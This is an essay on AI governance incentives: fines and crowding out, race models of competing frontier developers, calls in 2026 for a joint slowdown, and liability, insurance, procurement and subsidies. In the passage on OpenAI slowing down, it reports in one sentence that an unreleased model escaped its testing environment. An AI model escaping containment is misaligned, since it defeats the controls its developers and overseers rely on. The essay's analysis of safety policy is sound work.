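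One explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Before it, a parent who was often late had to worry about an unknown consequence, perhaps even losing the child's place. The fine suggested that the manager was mild and that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. Parents came later and later over the first few weeks, as if testing this, and had no reason to stop when the fine was removed.

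The other explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, but felt free to buy as much as they liked once it had a price. This is crowding out, in which a fine or payment weakens a person's own motive to do something. It easily explains why lateness rose, but to explain why lateness stayed high, we must also assume that people keep treating something as a commodity even after its price falls to zero.

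A legislator would draw a different lesson from each explanation. If parents had only learned that the manager was mild, a believable threat of a harsher penalty would have kept them punctual. If the fine had destroyed their consideration for the teacher, a larger fine might still have worked, but it would also have had to make up for the lost goodwill, and repealing the fine would not have restored that goodwill.

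The Haifa study covered only ten day-care centres in one city, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have deterred everyone. When other researchers later described a similar centre in an online survey, respondents said a fine would make them more punctual. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but they are a reason not to assume that the Haifa result applies generally.

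Crowding out appears well beyond Haifa. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed fifty experiments and found it common, and more common than the opposite effect, in which an incentive strengthens people's other motives. They give several reasons, including that an incentive can reveal that whoever set it distrusts people or wants to control them, and that it can make a moral choice look like a business transaction. They also describe many incentives that worked much as economists would predict. For example, former convicts in Italy committed fewer crimes when they expected a longer sentence for reoffending.

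### Laws that strengthen a norm

A law can also show people what others disapprove of. In Bicchieri's terms, it changes their beliefs about what others think they should do and, once they can see others complying, about what others do.

Smoking bans are a well-measured case. France banned smoking in workplaces in February 2007 and in bars and restaurants in January 2008. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* (Fong, Craig and colleagues, 2013) reports surveys of smokers and non-smokers taken shortly before the first ban and again in late 2008 and late 2012. The share of smokers who had seen people smoking inside on their last visit to a bar fell from about 97 per cent before the law to fewer than 4 per cent in late 2008. Smokers' support for the ban in bars rose from 29 per cent before the law to 61 per cent in late 2008 and 77 per cent in late 2012.

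The share of smokers who allowed no smoking in their own homes rose from 23 to 37 per cent. The law did not apply there, so fear of a fine cannot explain the change. But the survey had no comparison country, and media campaigns about second-hand smoke came before each stage of the ban. Smokers may also have come to support smoke-free bars because they found them pleasant. In Ireland, support for the pub ban among smokers similarly rose from 13 to 46 per cent, according to Cancer Research UK's *Smoking ban gets strong backing from Irish smokers* (2006).

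Funk's own study separates the effect of a law's message from that of its penalty more cleanly. In 1951 five Swiss cantons required citizens to vote and fined those who didn't, usually less than a dollar. Four later abolished the duty, at different times. Funk compared turnout across all the cantons from 1951 to 1999 and estimated that abolition lowered turnout by six to ten percentage points on average. A fine that small can hardly have been the reason people voted. Postal voting, whose convenience was worth far more to voters than avoiding the fine, had no significant effect on turnout.

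The effect of abolishing compulsory voting varied widely between cantons. Turnout fell most where it had been highest. In Zurich, where turnout was already declining, abolition made no measurable difference. This suggests that a law supports a norm best when most people already follow it.

Laws without any penalty have had mixed results. The Indian state of Karnataka made voting compulsory in 2015 without punishing nonvoters, and turnout in village elections rose by 6.5 to 14 percentage points, according to the University of Georgia's *'Toothless' compulsory voting can increase voter turnout*. But when the Swiss cantons of Vaud and Ticino changed their voting laws in the 1920s, turnout responded only in Vaud, where the fine exceeded a metalworker's average hourly wage, and not in Ticino, which had set no penalty.

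Experiments support the idea that laws can change what people consider acceptable. In *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) asked 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China about actions that become illegal past a set limit. They found that the law influenced how acceptable people considered these actions.

### When each effect appears

A penalty's effect depends on both its size and how people see it. A fine of less than a dollar helped to keep Swiss citizens voting, while a fine of $2.70 made Israeli parents less punctual in collecting their children from childcare. This is probably because the Swiss fine came with a declared civic duty and gave non-voters nothing in return, while the parents got extra childcare at a flat price however late they came. A small penalty may therefore deter people if they see it as a mark of disapproval but not if they see it as a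 price, whereas a large one can deter them either way.

The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine shows what else can make a difference. It began fining parents who collected their children late from its 32 leisure centres in January 2013, and late pick-ups fell by about 40 per cent, from an estimated 159 a month to 96. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, put the contrast with Haifa down to three features of the scheme:

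- A working group that included parents and staff spent a year designing it.
- The town justified the fines by the trouble that lateness caused staff, who had families of their own, and said little about money.
- The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, from €1 to €10 per quarter of an hour, and the town could exclude the children of parents who were persistently late.

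Two parents on the minimum wage would pay €12 for an hour's delay, more than either earned in an hour. Parents were also unsure of the worst that could happen, because the town had threatened exclusion but not yet used it.

Because all three features were introduced together, nobody can say which of them worked. The figure for 2012 is also an estimate, because only 11 of the centres had kept complete records. At those 11, late pick-ups between January and May fell from 271 to 157, though they rose at three of them.

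*Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (Tyran and Feld, 2006) reports a laboratory experiment on whether compliance depends on who sets the rule. Groups of people decided how much to contribute to a common pot. A penalty too small to deter anyone did not secure compliance when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance was much better when groups voted for the same kind of penalty themselves. The vote led members to expect cooperation from one another, and people tended to obey if they expected many others to.

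The effect of perceived fairness is harder to isolate, but a rule that people resent can clearly do damage. In December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of fifteen days. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that firefighters' sick days then rose from 6,432 to 13,431 in a year, apparently because many were angry. The limit was not their only grievance, because the fire commissioner had also cancelled their holiday bonuses in the meantime. *Inexpressive Law* (Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim, 2010) makes a related point with a mathematical model, in which a law that conflicts with an entrenched norm may fail to change people's values.

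Visibility matters because people can hardly disapprove of a breach they cannot see. Smoking in a bar, for example, is visible to anyone there. In an earlier and smaller version of the experiments on law and norms, Lane and Nosenzo (2019) found some evidence that a law influences norms more when breaches are likely to be deliberate and when others can measure them accurately.

### Starting with persuasion

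Regulators have tried to combine the benefits of goodwill and penalties. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) proposed a way to do this, presenting good regulation of business as a mixture of persuasion and sanctions. The approach is usually pictured as a pyramid, and Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes its steps. The regulator first explains what the rule is for and asks the company to comply. If that fails, it sends warning letters or imposes civil penalties. Criminal penalties and the loss of the company's licence are at the top of the pyramid.

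Most companies should never get beyond the bottom step. Those that want to behave well are not insulted with threats, and Braithwaite's web page *Responsive regulation* explains that companies cooperate at the bottom partly because they can see that the regulator can move up if they refuse. *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (Valerie Braithwaite, 2007) adds that officials should explain their disapproval fully, listen to objections and step back down once cooperation resumes. Asnières did something similar, with a year of consultation and the threat of exclusion in reserve.

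John Braithwaite (2005) concedes in *Responsive regulation and developing economics* that the approach needs a "big stick" at the top of its enforcement pyramid, which is expensive and requires a capable state. Regulators have also found gradual escalation hard to carry out. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that the pyramid appeals to regulators partly because it justifies the professional freedom they want anyway. That freedom lets a regulator who is too friendly with a company delay penalties by claiming that persuasion needs more time.

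### From parents to frontier developers

Almost all of this evidence concerns individuals who faced small penalties. A frontier developer is a company with billions of dollars at stake and lawyers who can work out what a breach would cost. It may treat a fine as a price from the start, leaving little moral motivation for the fine to crowd out. In *Rewards and Regulation*, Braithwaite (2002) likewise expects firms to play games with regulators, and he concludes that punishment is more useful than reward in regulating them.

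The people inside a company still have their own motives, and organisations do not always respond to financial incentives as intended. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite fines in Norway that were meant to shorten hospital stays but lengthened them, and an English policy that got good results by appealing to hospital managers' pride and shame. Hospitals resemble AI companies more than parents do, though hospitals do not race one another to release a product.

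A law could weaken or strengthen the motive of an AI company's staff to act safely. If a compliance department takes over safety, engineers may decide that it is no longer their problem and do only what the checklist requires. But a legal duty could also help an engineer who wants to delay a release, because managers who would dismiss a personal worry may listen to a warning that the company is about to break the law. Nobody has measured how large either effect is.

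Direct evidence on how AI developers react to regulation is scarce. Baum had little research on AI to draw on in 2017, and the best-measured cases of laws changing people's motives involve parents, voters and smokers. The New York employers who gave up automated hiring tools before anyone enforced the law did react to an AI rule, but they were software buyers rather than developers, and they may have acted more from fear of lawsuits than from conscience. California's SB 53 offers a possible test, since its main duties apply only above a revenue threshold. Researchers could compare safety work at developers above and below the threshold, although there are few such companies and they differ in many other ways.

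Until someone studies how penalties affect AI companies' motive to act safely, the conditions that mattered in other settings can only suggest what to examine. SB 53's capped penalty lets a large company estimate what a breach will cost, much as a posted fine did for parents who collected their children late from day care. The European Union's maximum fine grows with a company's turnover, so it is much harder to treat as a fee.

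The finding that people obey rules they choose is somewhat encouraging for the White House Accord, since the six companies publicly accepted its terms. It is also awkward for legislators, because companies may comply more willingly with a law they helped write, but their involvement can also weaken the law, as Anthropic's leaked draft shows. Asnières included parents in its working group, but staff and elected officials also took part, and the town council made the final decision.

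A law may help make publishing a safety framework a norm, because outsiders can see whether a developer has done it. But they cannot easily see how hard its staff looked for dangerous behaviour, so public disapproval is likely to be weakest for the choices that are also hardest to regulate.

Responsive regulation would suit AI in some respects, because a regulator with only a handful of frontier developers to oversee could get to know each one and adjust its approach. But it would also need a severe measure that it could use. If the regulator had to prove an imminent catastrophe in court before blocking a model, as Anthropic's draft proposed, it would have little to threaten a developer with in an ordinary dispute.

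The pyramid also relies on the regulator being able to step in after persuasion fails. An inspector who trusts a bad nursing home manager can fine the home a month later, although residents may suffer in the meantime. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that anyone needs to run it), no later penalty can recall the copies. For such decisions, a regulator would have to begin near the top of the pyramid and accept some loss of goodwill.

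## Why competing developers give safety less than they would together choose

Frontier developers compete with one another, unlike the parents, voters and smokers in the studies of fines. A company that holds back a model for more testing has to consider what its rivals will release in the meantime. All the developers might prefer a slower pace for everyone and still rush, because any one that slowed down alone would lose customers and investors. This is a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, although all would be better off if all cooperated.

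If frontier AI is a social dilemma, current incentives favour speed even among developers who care about safety. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of when this happens and how large the effect could be. We can use these models to see what someone has to believe to accept or reject the premise that frontier AI is a social dilemma, but not to learn how real companies behave.

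### A race with one winner

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

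Suppose two teams each have a capability between 0 and 1, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster. If both know who is ahead, the trailing team has nothing to lose by cutting its safety to zero. The leader then sets its safety equal to its lead, the most it can choose without falling behind. If the capabilities are picked at random, the lead averages one third, so safety also averages one third and the average risk of disaster is 67 per cent.

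More competitors make this worse because they tend to narrow the gap between the best two teams. With five teams, that gap is only a sixth on average, and the risk rises to 83 per cent.

More information can also raise the risk that the winning team's AI is unsafe. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. Cutting safety by 0.01 from there raises a team's chance of winning from 50 to about 51 per cent but lowers the chance that its AI is safe from 50 to 49 per cent, so the team gains nothing. The risk is then 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when the teams know both capabilities.

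If each team values its rival's safe success half as much as its own, the risk when both know their positions falls from 67 to 42 per cent. The model assumes a single race in which the first AI decides everything, whereas today's developers release one system after another and often overtake each other.

### The price of one more month

A newer paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), estimates how much faster developers go when they compete. Its model covers three developers during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) to use for making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

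Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so 1 per cent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. A slower developer has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each dangerous level of capability, which lowers the cumulative hazard, but it also spends longer at each level, which raises it. Under Gan's main assumptions the first effect is larger, and an extra month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard most when developers are moving fast.

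A developer's hurdle is the smallest reduction in hazard for which it would accept one more month of delay. If all three developers followed a common rule that maximised their combined payoff, the hurdle would equal the monthly discount rate, which is the cost of getting their money a month later. Gan sets this rate at 0.25 per cent. Two things raise the hurdle when developers choose separately.

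One reason is the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the value of all three, but each considers only its own loss and so counts only a third of the harm that its speed causes.

Developers also compete for a prize, commercial leadership of the industry, and arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning it. In Gan's main case, each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year's lead multiplies them by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this contest, since one developer will win the prize however fast they all go.

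Together these give a formula for the hurdle of a racing developer:

Racing hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate. κ (kappa) measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π here stands for the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5:

3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0075 + 0.075 = 0.0825

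The racing hurdle is therefore about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The contest accounts for 7.5 percentage points of it, and discounting and the hazard externality account for the other 0.75. If a month of delay lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.05, the three developers together would gain twenty times what they lost by waiting, yet none of them would accept the delay alone.

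| Arrangement | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no advantage in arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
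| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months by stopping nearly all capability research for years, which no government or company has come close to proposing. A rule that allows only a year's delay still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe. The common rule is also best only for the developers, because it doesn't account for the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else or for what people would lose by waiting longer for better AI.

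The contest and the externality reinforce each other. A racing developer counts only a third of the hazard, so it gives every private gain from speed, including better odds of winning the prize, three times the weight it should. With both forces at work, developers would spend 50 per cent of their compute on capability research. They would spend 3.1 per cent if they competed for the prize but took full account of the hazard their own research adds, and 0.33 per cent if they had no reason to arrive early.

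### Audits that leave speed alone

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which does not limit how fast its signatories develop AI. Each developer still gains as much from arriving early as it did before, so in the model the Accord does not slow the race.

The Accord's audits could still reduce the danger by making developers work harder on safety. Suppose the audits led every developer to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute. The additional safety knowledge would make speed less dangerous, and developers would respond by going faster, putting all of the remaining 75 per cent into capability research. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4 per cent.

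A drop of 21 percentage points would be a large benefit, so the model is no reason to dismiss audits. But it suggests that people who want to turn the Accord into law are asking for too little if they only want its present terms made binding, because the law would then enforce the audits and still let each developer set its own pace.

A voluntary promise to slow down has a different weakness, which is that if all three developers adopted the common pace, each would gain by secretly speeding up again. If only one slowed to that pace, its rivals would cut their capability research from 50 to 35 per cent of compute. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one a common rule would bring.

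Gan finds one other way to slow the race. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the reason to rush would disappear. In practice, developers would publish late or keep some research private, and foreign competitors could use any research that was published.

### What the numbers rest on

Gan took the 18-month takeoff, the 75 per cent probability and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These are assumptions about a scenario, not estimates of what will happen. Nobody has measured κ either. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research and calculated the κ that would lead them to do so.

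The importance of the contest therefore follows largely from the assumed speed. At that speed, a month of delay would reduce the hazard by 8.3 per cent. Discounting and the externality explain only 0.75 percentage points of the developers' refusal to delay, so the prize has to explain the rest. The model can be used to calculate how strongly the prize must attract developers if they race this fast, but it isn't evidence that they do.

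The results also depend on the level of danger. If full speed carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. Removing the contest before the externality then closes 69 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule, down from 91 per cent in the original case. Removing it after the externality closes 20 per cent, down from 39.

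No value of κ fits if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent. With the shorter takeoff, if κ stays at 0.075, developers race even harder and spend 95 per cent of their compute on capability research. With the lower probability of catastrophe, a month of delay is worth so little that discounting and the externality push developers past the assumed speed even without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but the model's figure should be higher because it assumes a takeoff at full speed. In both cases developers still race, and only Gan's explanation of how fast they race fails.

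A deeper objection is that delay may not make anyone safer. If developers learned nothing from safety research during the extra months, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models. In Gan's model, racing developers would then not slow down, and a common rule would not require them to. People who expect safety research to progress mainly by studying more capable models have some reason to doubt that long delays would help.

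Gan's model is also little help in judging whether competition reduces safety research, because it fixes the amount each developer does. And it assumes that developers earn no revenue from customers during the takeoff period, even though customers are one of the main reasons to think competition can improve safety.

### Customers who pay for safety

Companies in most industries have commercial reasons to make safe products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how these reasons could apply to AI. Customers who prefer safe products will pay more for them, and a company that releases dangerous ones risks lawsuits, tighter regulation and damage to its reputation. A company that expects to stay in business for a long time should take all of this into account.

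The three authors, who worked at OpenAI at the time, doubted that these incentives were strong enough. Customers can choose safer products only if they can judge how safe each one is, and most cannot assess a complex AI model, just as passengers cannot assess an aircraft's software. Harm may also fall on people who never bought the product. In 2018, Volkswagen recalled over 8,000 vehicles because of a possible brake fault that put pedestrians at risk as well as drivers, though the pedestrians had no say in which car the drivers chose.

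*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) makes a stronger case for competition. In its mathematical model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking damages its agency's reputation. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and wins business from its rivals. The agencies therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits.

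Competition for business leads the developers Gan describes to rush, but it leads the travel agencies Tsoy describes to be careful. The effects differ because an agency quickly learns when its chatbot has misled a customer, and it bears much of the loss.

The provider in Tsoy's model has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because its work benefits every firm that uses its AI model, but it collects only part of that benefit in fees. It may therefore invest too little. Frontier developers are in the same position. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards raise investment, whether they apply to the provider or to the firms, and does not find that weak rules backfire, as Laufer and colleagues did. But strict standards reduce profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

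Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophes. Customers can punish a developer for toxic or inaccurate answers because these happen often and leave customers able to respond. Customers have little chance to learn from a rare disaster, and may have none if it is large enough. The premise that incentives favour speed is therefore much more plausible for rare, severe harms than for everyday faults.

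### When rivals can cooperate

Even where competition rewards haste, it does not have to end in a race. Askell and colleagues name five conditions that make cooperation between developers more likely:

- They trust each other to act responsibly.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A developer that cooperates alone does not lose much.
- A developer that exploits the others' caution does not gain much.
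- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

A simple example with made-up payoffs shows how the conditions combine. Two developers each choose to be careful or to rush, and the numbers are one developer's payoffs.

| Case | Both careful | Rushes alone | Careful alone | Both rush | Being careful pays if the chance that the rival is careful exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Never |
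| Smaller gain from rushing alone | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Smaller loss from being careful alone as well | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/3 |

In the social dilemma, trust does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still gains by rushing, with a payoff of 4 instead of 3. Once the payoff from rushing alone falls to 2, a developer does best by matching its rival, and trust can determine the outcome. If a developer also loses less by being careful alone, the developers need less trust to cooperate.

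Reducing the advantage of being first could make catastrophe considerably less likely. Gan calculates that if arriving early improved the odds of winning half as much, three racing developers would spend 8 per cent of their compute on capability research instead of 50, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. Askell and colleagues point out that the advantage may be smaller than companies believe. Late entrants to a market can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies have found that they often do better than the pioneers.

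They recommend that developers collaborate on research, open more of their work to oversight, strengthen incentives to follow safety standards, and correct harmful misconceptions about AI development. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. A developer that assumes the worst of its rivals has a reason to rush, and rushing confirms the rivals' suspicions about it.

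### The calls for a joint slowdown

In late 2026 the leading developers began asking to be slowed down together. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He promised that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling "as needed", and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards.

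In the same essay, Pachocki describes a social dilemma that he is part of. He says that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier, but he stresses that he does not necessarily think greatly accelerating research is "the right collective action".

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling for developers to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman agreed, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Brewster 2026, *'Dario is right'*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

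Amodei hoped that the leading developers could agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from the US government and other democracies. He compared a speed limit on self-improving AI to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side with a deterrent. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, including offices and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Huamani and Chan quote Altman as saying that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

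On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed its next model by six weeks, which he called "very substantial". He also said that over 100 staff were moving to safety work, and he asked Congress for rules, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which developers would raise as they became more confident in its safety. They argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

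### What an offer to slow down reveals

A developer that offers to slow down if its rivals do the same would probably rather have everyone slow down than have everyone race, because the rivals might accept. The offer also implies that the developer expects to lose something by slowing down alone. The calls of 2026 therefore support the premise that present incentives favour speed.

In every row of the payoff table, a developer prefers mutual caution (a payoff of 3) to a race (1), so it could sincerely propose an agreement to be cautious. Such a proposal doesn't show whether the agreement would last. In the social dilemma, the developer would break it as soon as its rival complied. In the other two rows, it would have a reason to comply even without enforcement.

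A conditional offer of this kind also requires no sacrifice until others accept it. Making one may even be profitable, since a shared speed limit could protect the companies that are already ahead, whether or not that is why they want it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set the limits for everyone. He also opposed Amodei's idea of exempting them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

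OpenAI has slowed down without waiting for other developers to agree to do the same. It paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its testing environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Altman and Brockman later wrote that a pause in September came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the models of competition, in which no developer ever holds back alone.

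A developer that delays briefly may still be racing. On Gan's numbers, arriving six weeks after two evenly matched rivals would lower its chance of winning the prize only from 33 to about 31 per cent. The delay would also slightly reduce the danger it faces, and for small delays the two effects nearly cancel out. A racing developer has already slowed to the point where waiting another month is just short of worthwhile. A delay of a year or more while rivals carried on would be much stronger evidence that a company puts safety before its competitive position.

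### Agreeing on what to limit

On 22 November, Pachocki made the most specific proposal for a common limit. He proposed that developers commit to not crossing it until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. He suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model, after its first stage of training, predicts the next piece of text. Lower scores mean better prediction. The logarithm of OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

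Perplexity scores are hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word. This lowers their perplexity per token, so they would look closer to a fixed limit than equally capable OpenAI models. Each company also tests its models on its own private code.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a more serious problem on 4 December. He warned that if developers limited only the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful outputs, and that this "may be a more dangerous path". He noted that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, score almost the same after the first stage, at about 0.904. Anthropic's index of overall capability rates them at 127 and 142.5, as The Rupture Brief's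 *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) recounts. A limit on one part of development would have the same weakness as Gan's audits, because developers would compete harder on whatever it left unrestricted.

The companies also differ on who should enforce a limit. OpenAI has pledged to work on voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support", while Amodei wants legislation. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them" and that even an American law would fail if China and Europe followed different rules. In Gan's model, each developer gains by leaving a voluntary agreement, which supports Fauchet's first point. The model does not cover foreign competitors. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks the necessary cooperation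 between countries is "highly unrealistic" at present.

Any agreement would need some way for developers to check on each other, but the models seem to support opposite conclusions about how much developers should reveal. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that developers take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. Gan cites recent work by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, who found that a slower pace is harder to sustain when developers can hide their capabilities. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed might resolve this conflict by telling the other companies whether a developer had stayed within the limit without revealing how far ahead or behind it was.

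## Rewards and penalties that institutions can attach to safety

A developer racing its rivals has less reason to rush if carelessness costs more or care costs less. Courts, insurers, government buyers and funders can change both costs without waiting for developers to reach an agreement. But each needs a way to tell careful work from careless work, and developers have reasons to obscure the difference.

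### Liability

Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it has happened. Under negligence rules the developer pays only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. Either way, the developer, which usually knows its model best, can choose the precautions that prevent the most harm for the money.

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of causing $50 million of damage, and $2 million of extra testing would halve that chance. For a developer that expects to pay for all the damage, testing reduces expected losses by $2.5 million, which is more than the tests cost. A start-up with assets of only $20 million cannot lose more than that, so testing reduces its expected losses by only $1 million. It does better financially to skip the tests and risk bankruptcy. Frontier developers have much more to lose, but the damage from a catastrophe could exceed the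 assets of any company.

Companies can also shield themselves from liability by putting risky work in a subsidiary with few assets or by using contracts to pass losses to customers. Fear of lawsuits may even discourage testing, because a plaintiff can demand the test records and use a worrying result against the company.

Which company in the supply chain is liable may matter less than one would expect. In Tsoy's model of travel agencies that buy access to a chatbot, the results are similar whether the agencies or the AI provider must cover the losses when the chatbot misleads a customer. This is plausibly because the two sides bargain over fees, so agencies pay less for a chatbot that exposes them to losses.

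People harmed by AI in the United States rely mostly on ordinary state law about negligence and defective products. Cases such as the class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident will test how well that law handles harm from AI. The European Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but a broader EU directive that treats software as a product is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It will let people claim compensation for injuries from defective AI without proving that the maker was careless.

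### Insurance

Insurance turns the cost of a possible future lawsuit into a yearly premium for the developer. The insurer, which has its own money at stake, can charge less to developers who take precautions or refuse to cover those who don't. But an insured developer has less to lose from an accident and may take less care. It may also hide known faults from the insurer or look for an insurer that asks fewer questions.

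Insurers struggle to price AI risk because there are few past claims, models change every few months, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Since January 2026, standard policy wording has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general business cover. A few specialists, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, test AI agents and then insure against their errors. This cover may improve everyday reliability, but private insurers cap their payouts, so they have little reason to care how far the losses from a disaster would exceed the cap.

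### Government purchasing

A government that buys AI can require safety tests as a condition of the contract, without passing a law. Taxpayers bear any extra cost. The condition binds only companies that want the money. Those companies can meet it only formally, or build a carefully tested version for the government while selling a different one to everyone else. Officials in a hurry for a new system may waive the condition.

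Buyers can also use the same power against a safeguard. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to drop terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to suppliers with links to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. Whatever the merits of the department's case, other suppliers could see that they might lose government work over a restriction adopted in the name of safety.

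### Subsidies and prizes

Subsidies lower the cost of safety work, and taxpayers or charitable donors pay for them. Funders can add conditions, such as an ethics review of the research. A company can game a subsidy by relabelling ordinary product work as safety research, or by taking the money and cutting its own safety spending by the same amount.

In Tsoy's model, a subsidy can be wasted even if nobody cheats. Each agency aims for a certain total amount of safety training, counting both the provider's work and its own. Suppose the target is 100 units, and the provider supplies 40 of them. If a subsidy persuades the provider to supply 60, each agency cuts its own contribution from 60 to 40, and the chatbots are no safer. A subsidy to the provider raises the total only once the provider does so much that the agencies do no training themselves. Subsidising the agencies works better. If doubling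 the safety training halves the losses from accidents, halving the agencies' cost of training raises their target to about 141 units.

Fines that doubled the cost of accidents would also raise the target to 141 units. The two policies have the same effect on safety, but fines reduce profits and may discourage firms from using AI, while subsidies raise profits and encourage its use at the taxpayer's expense. The provider tends to invest more in safety if customers pay a flat subscription instead of a price per word, because it then keeps more of the value that its safety work creates. These results apply only to everyday errors and assume that regulators enforce their rules perfectly.

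A prize pays only for success, so a company gains nothing by relabelling other spending as safety work. But judges must be able to recognise success, which is easier for a new safety test than for a safe model. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, offered $250,000 for new tests of AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. Both sums are a tiny fraction of what the leading developers spend on making models more capable.

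### Choosing between rewards and penalties

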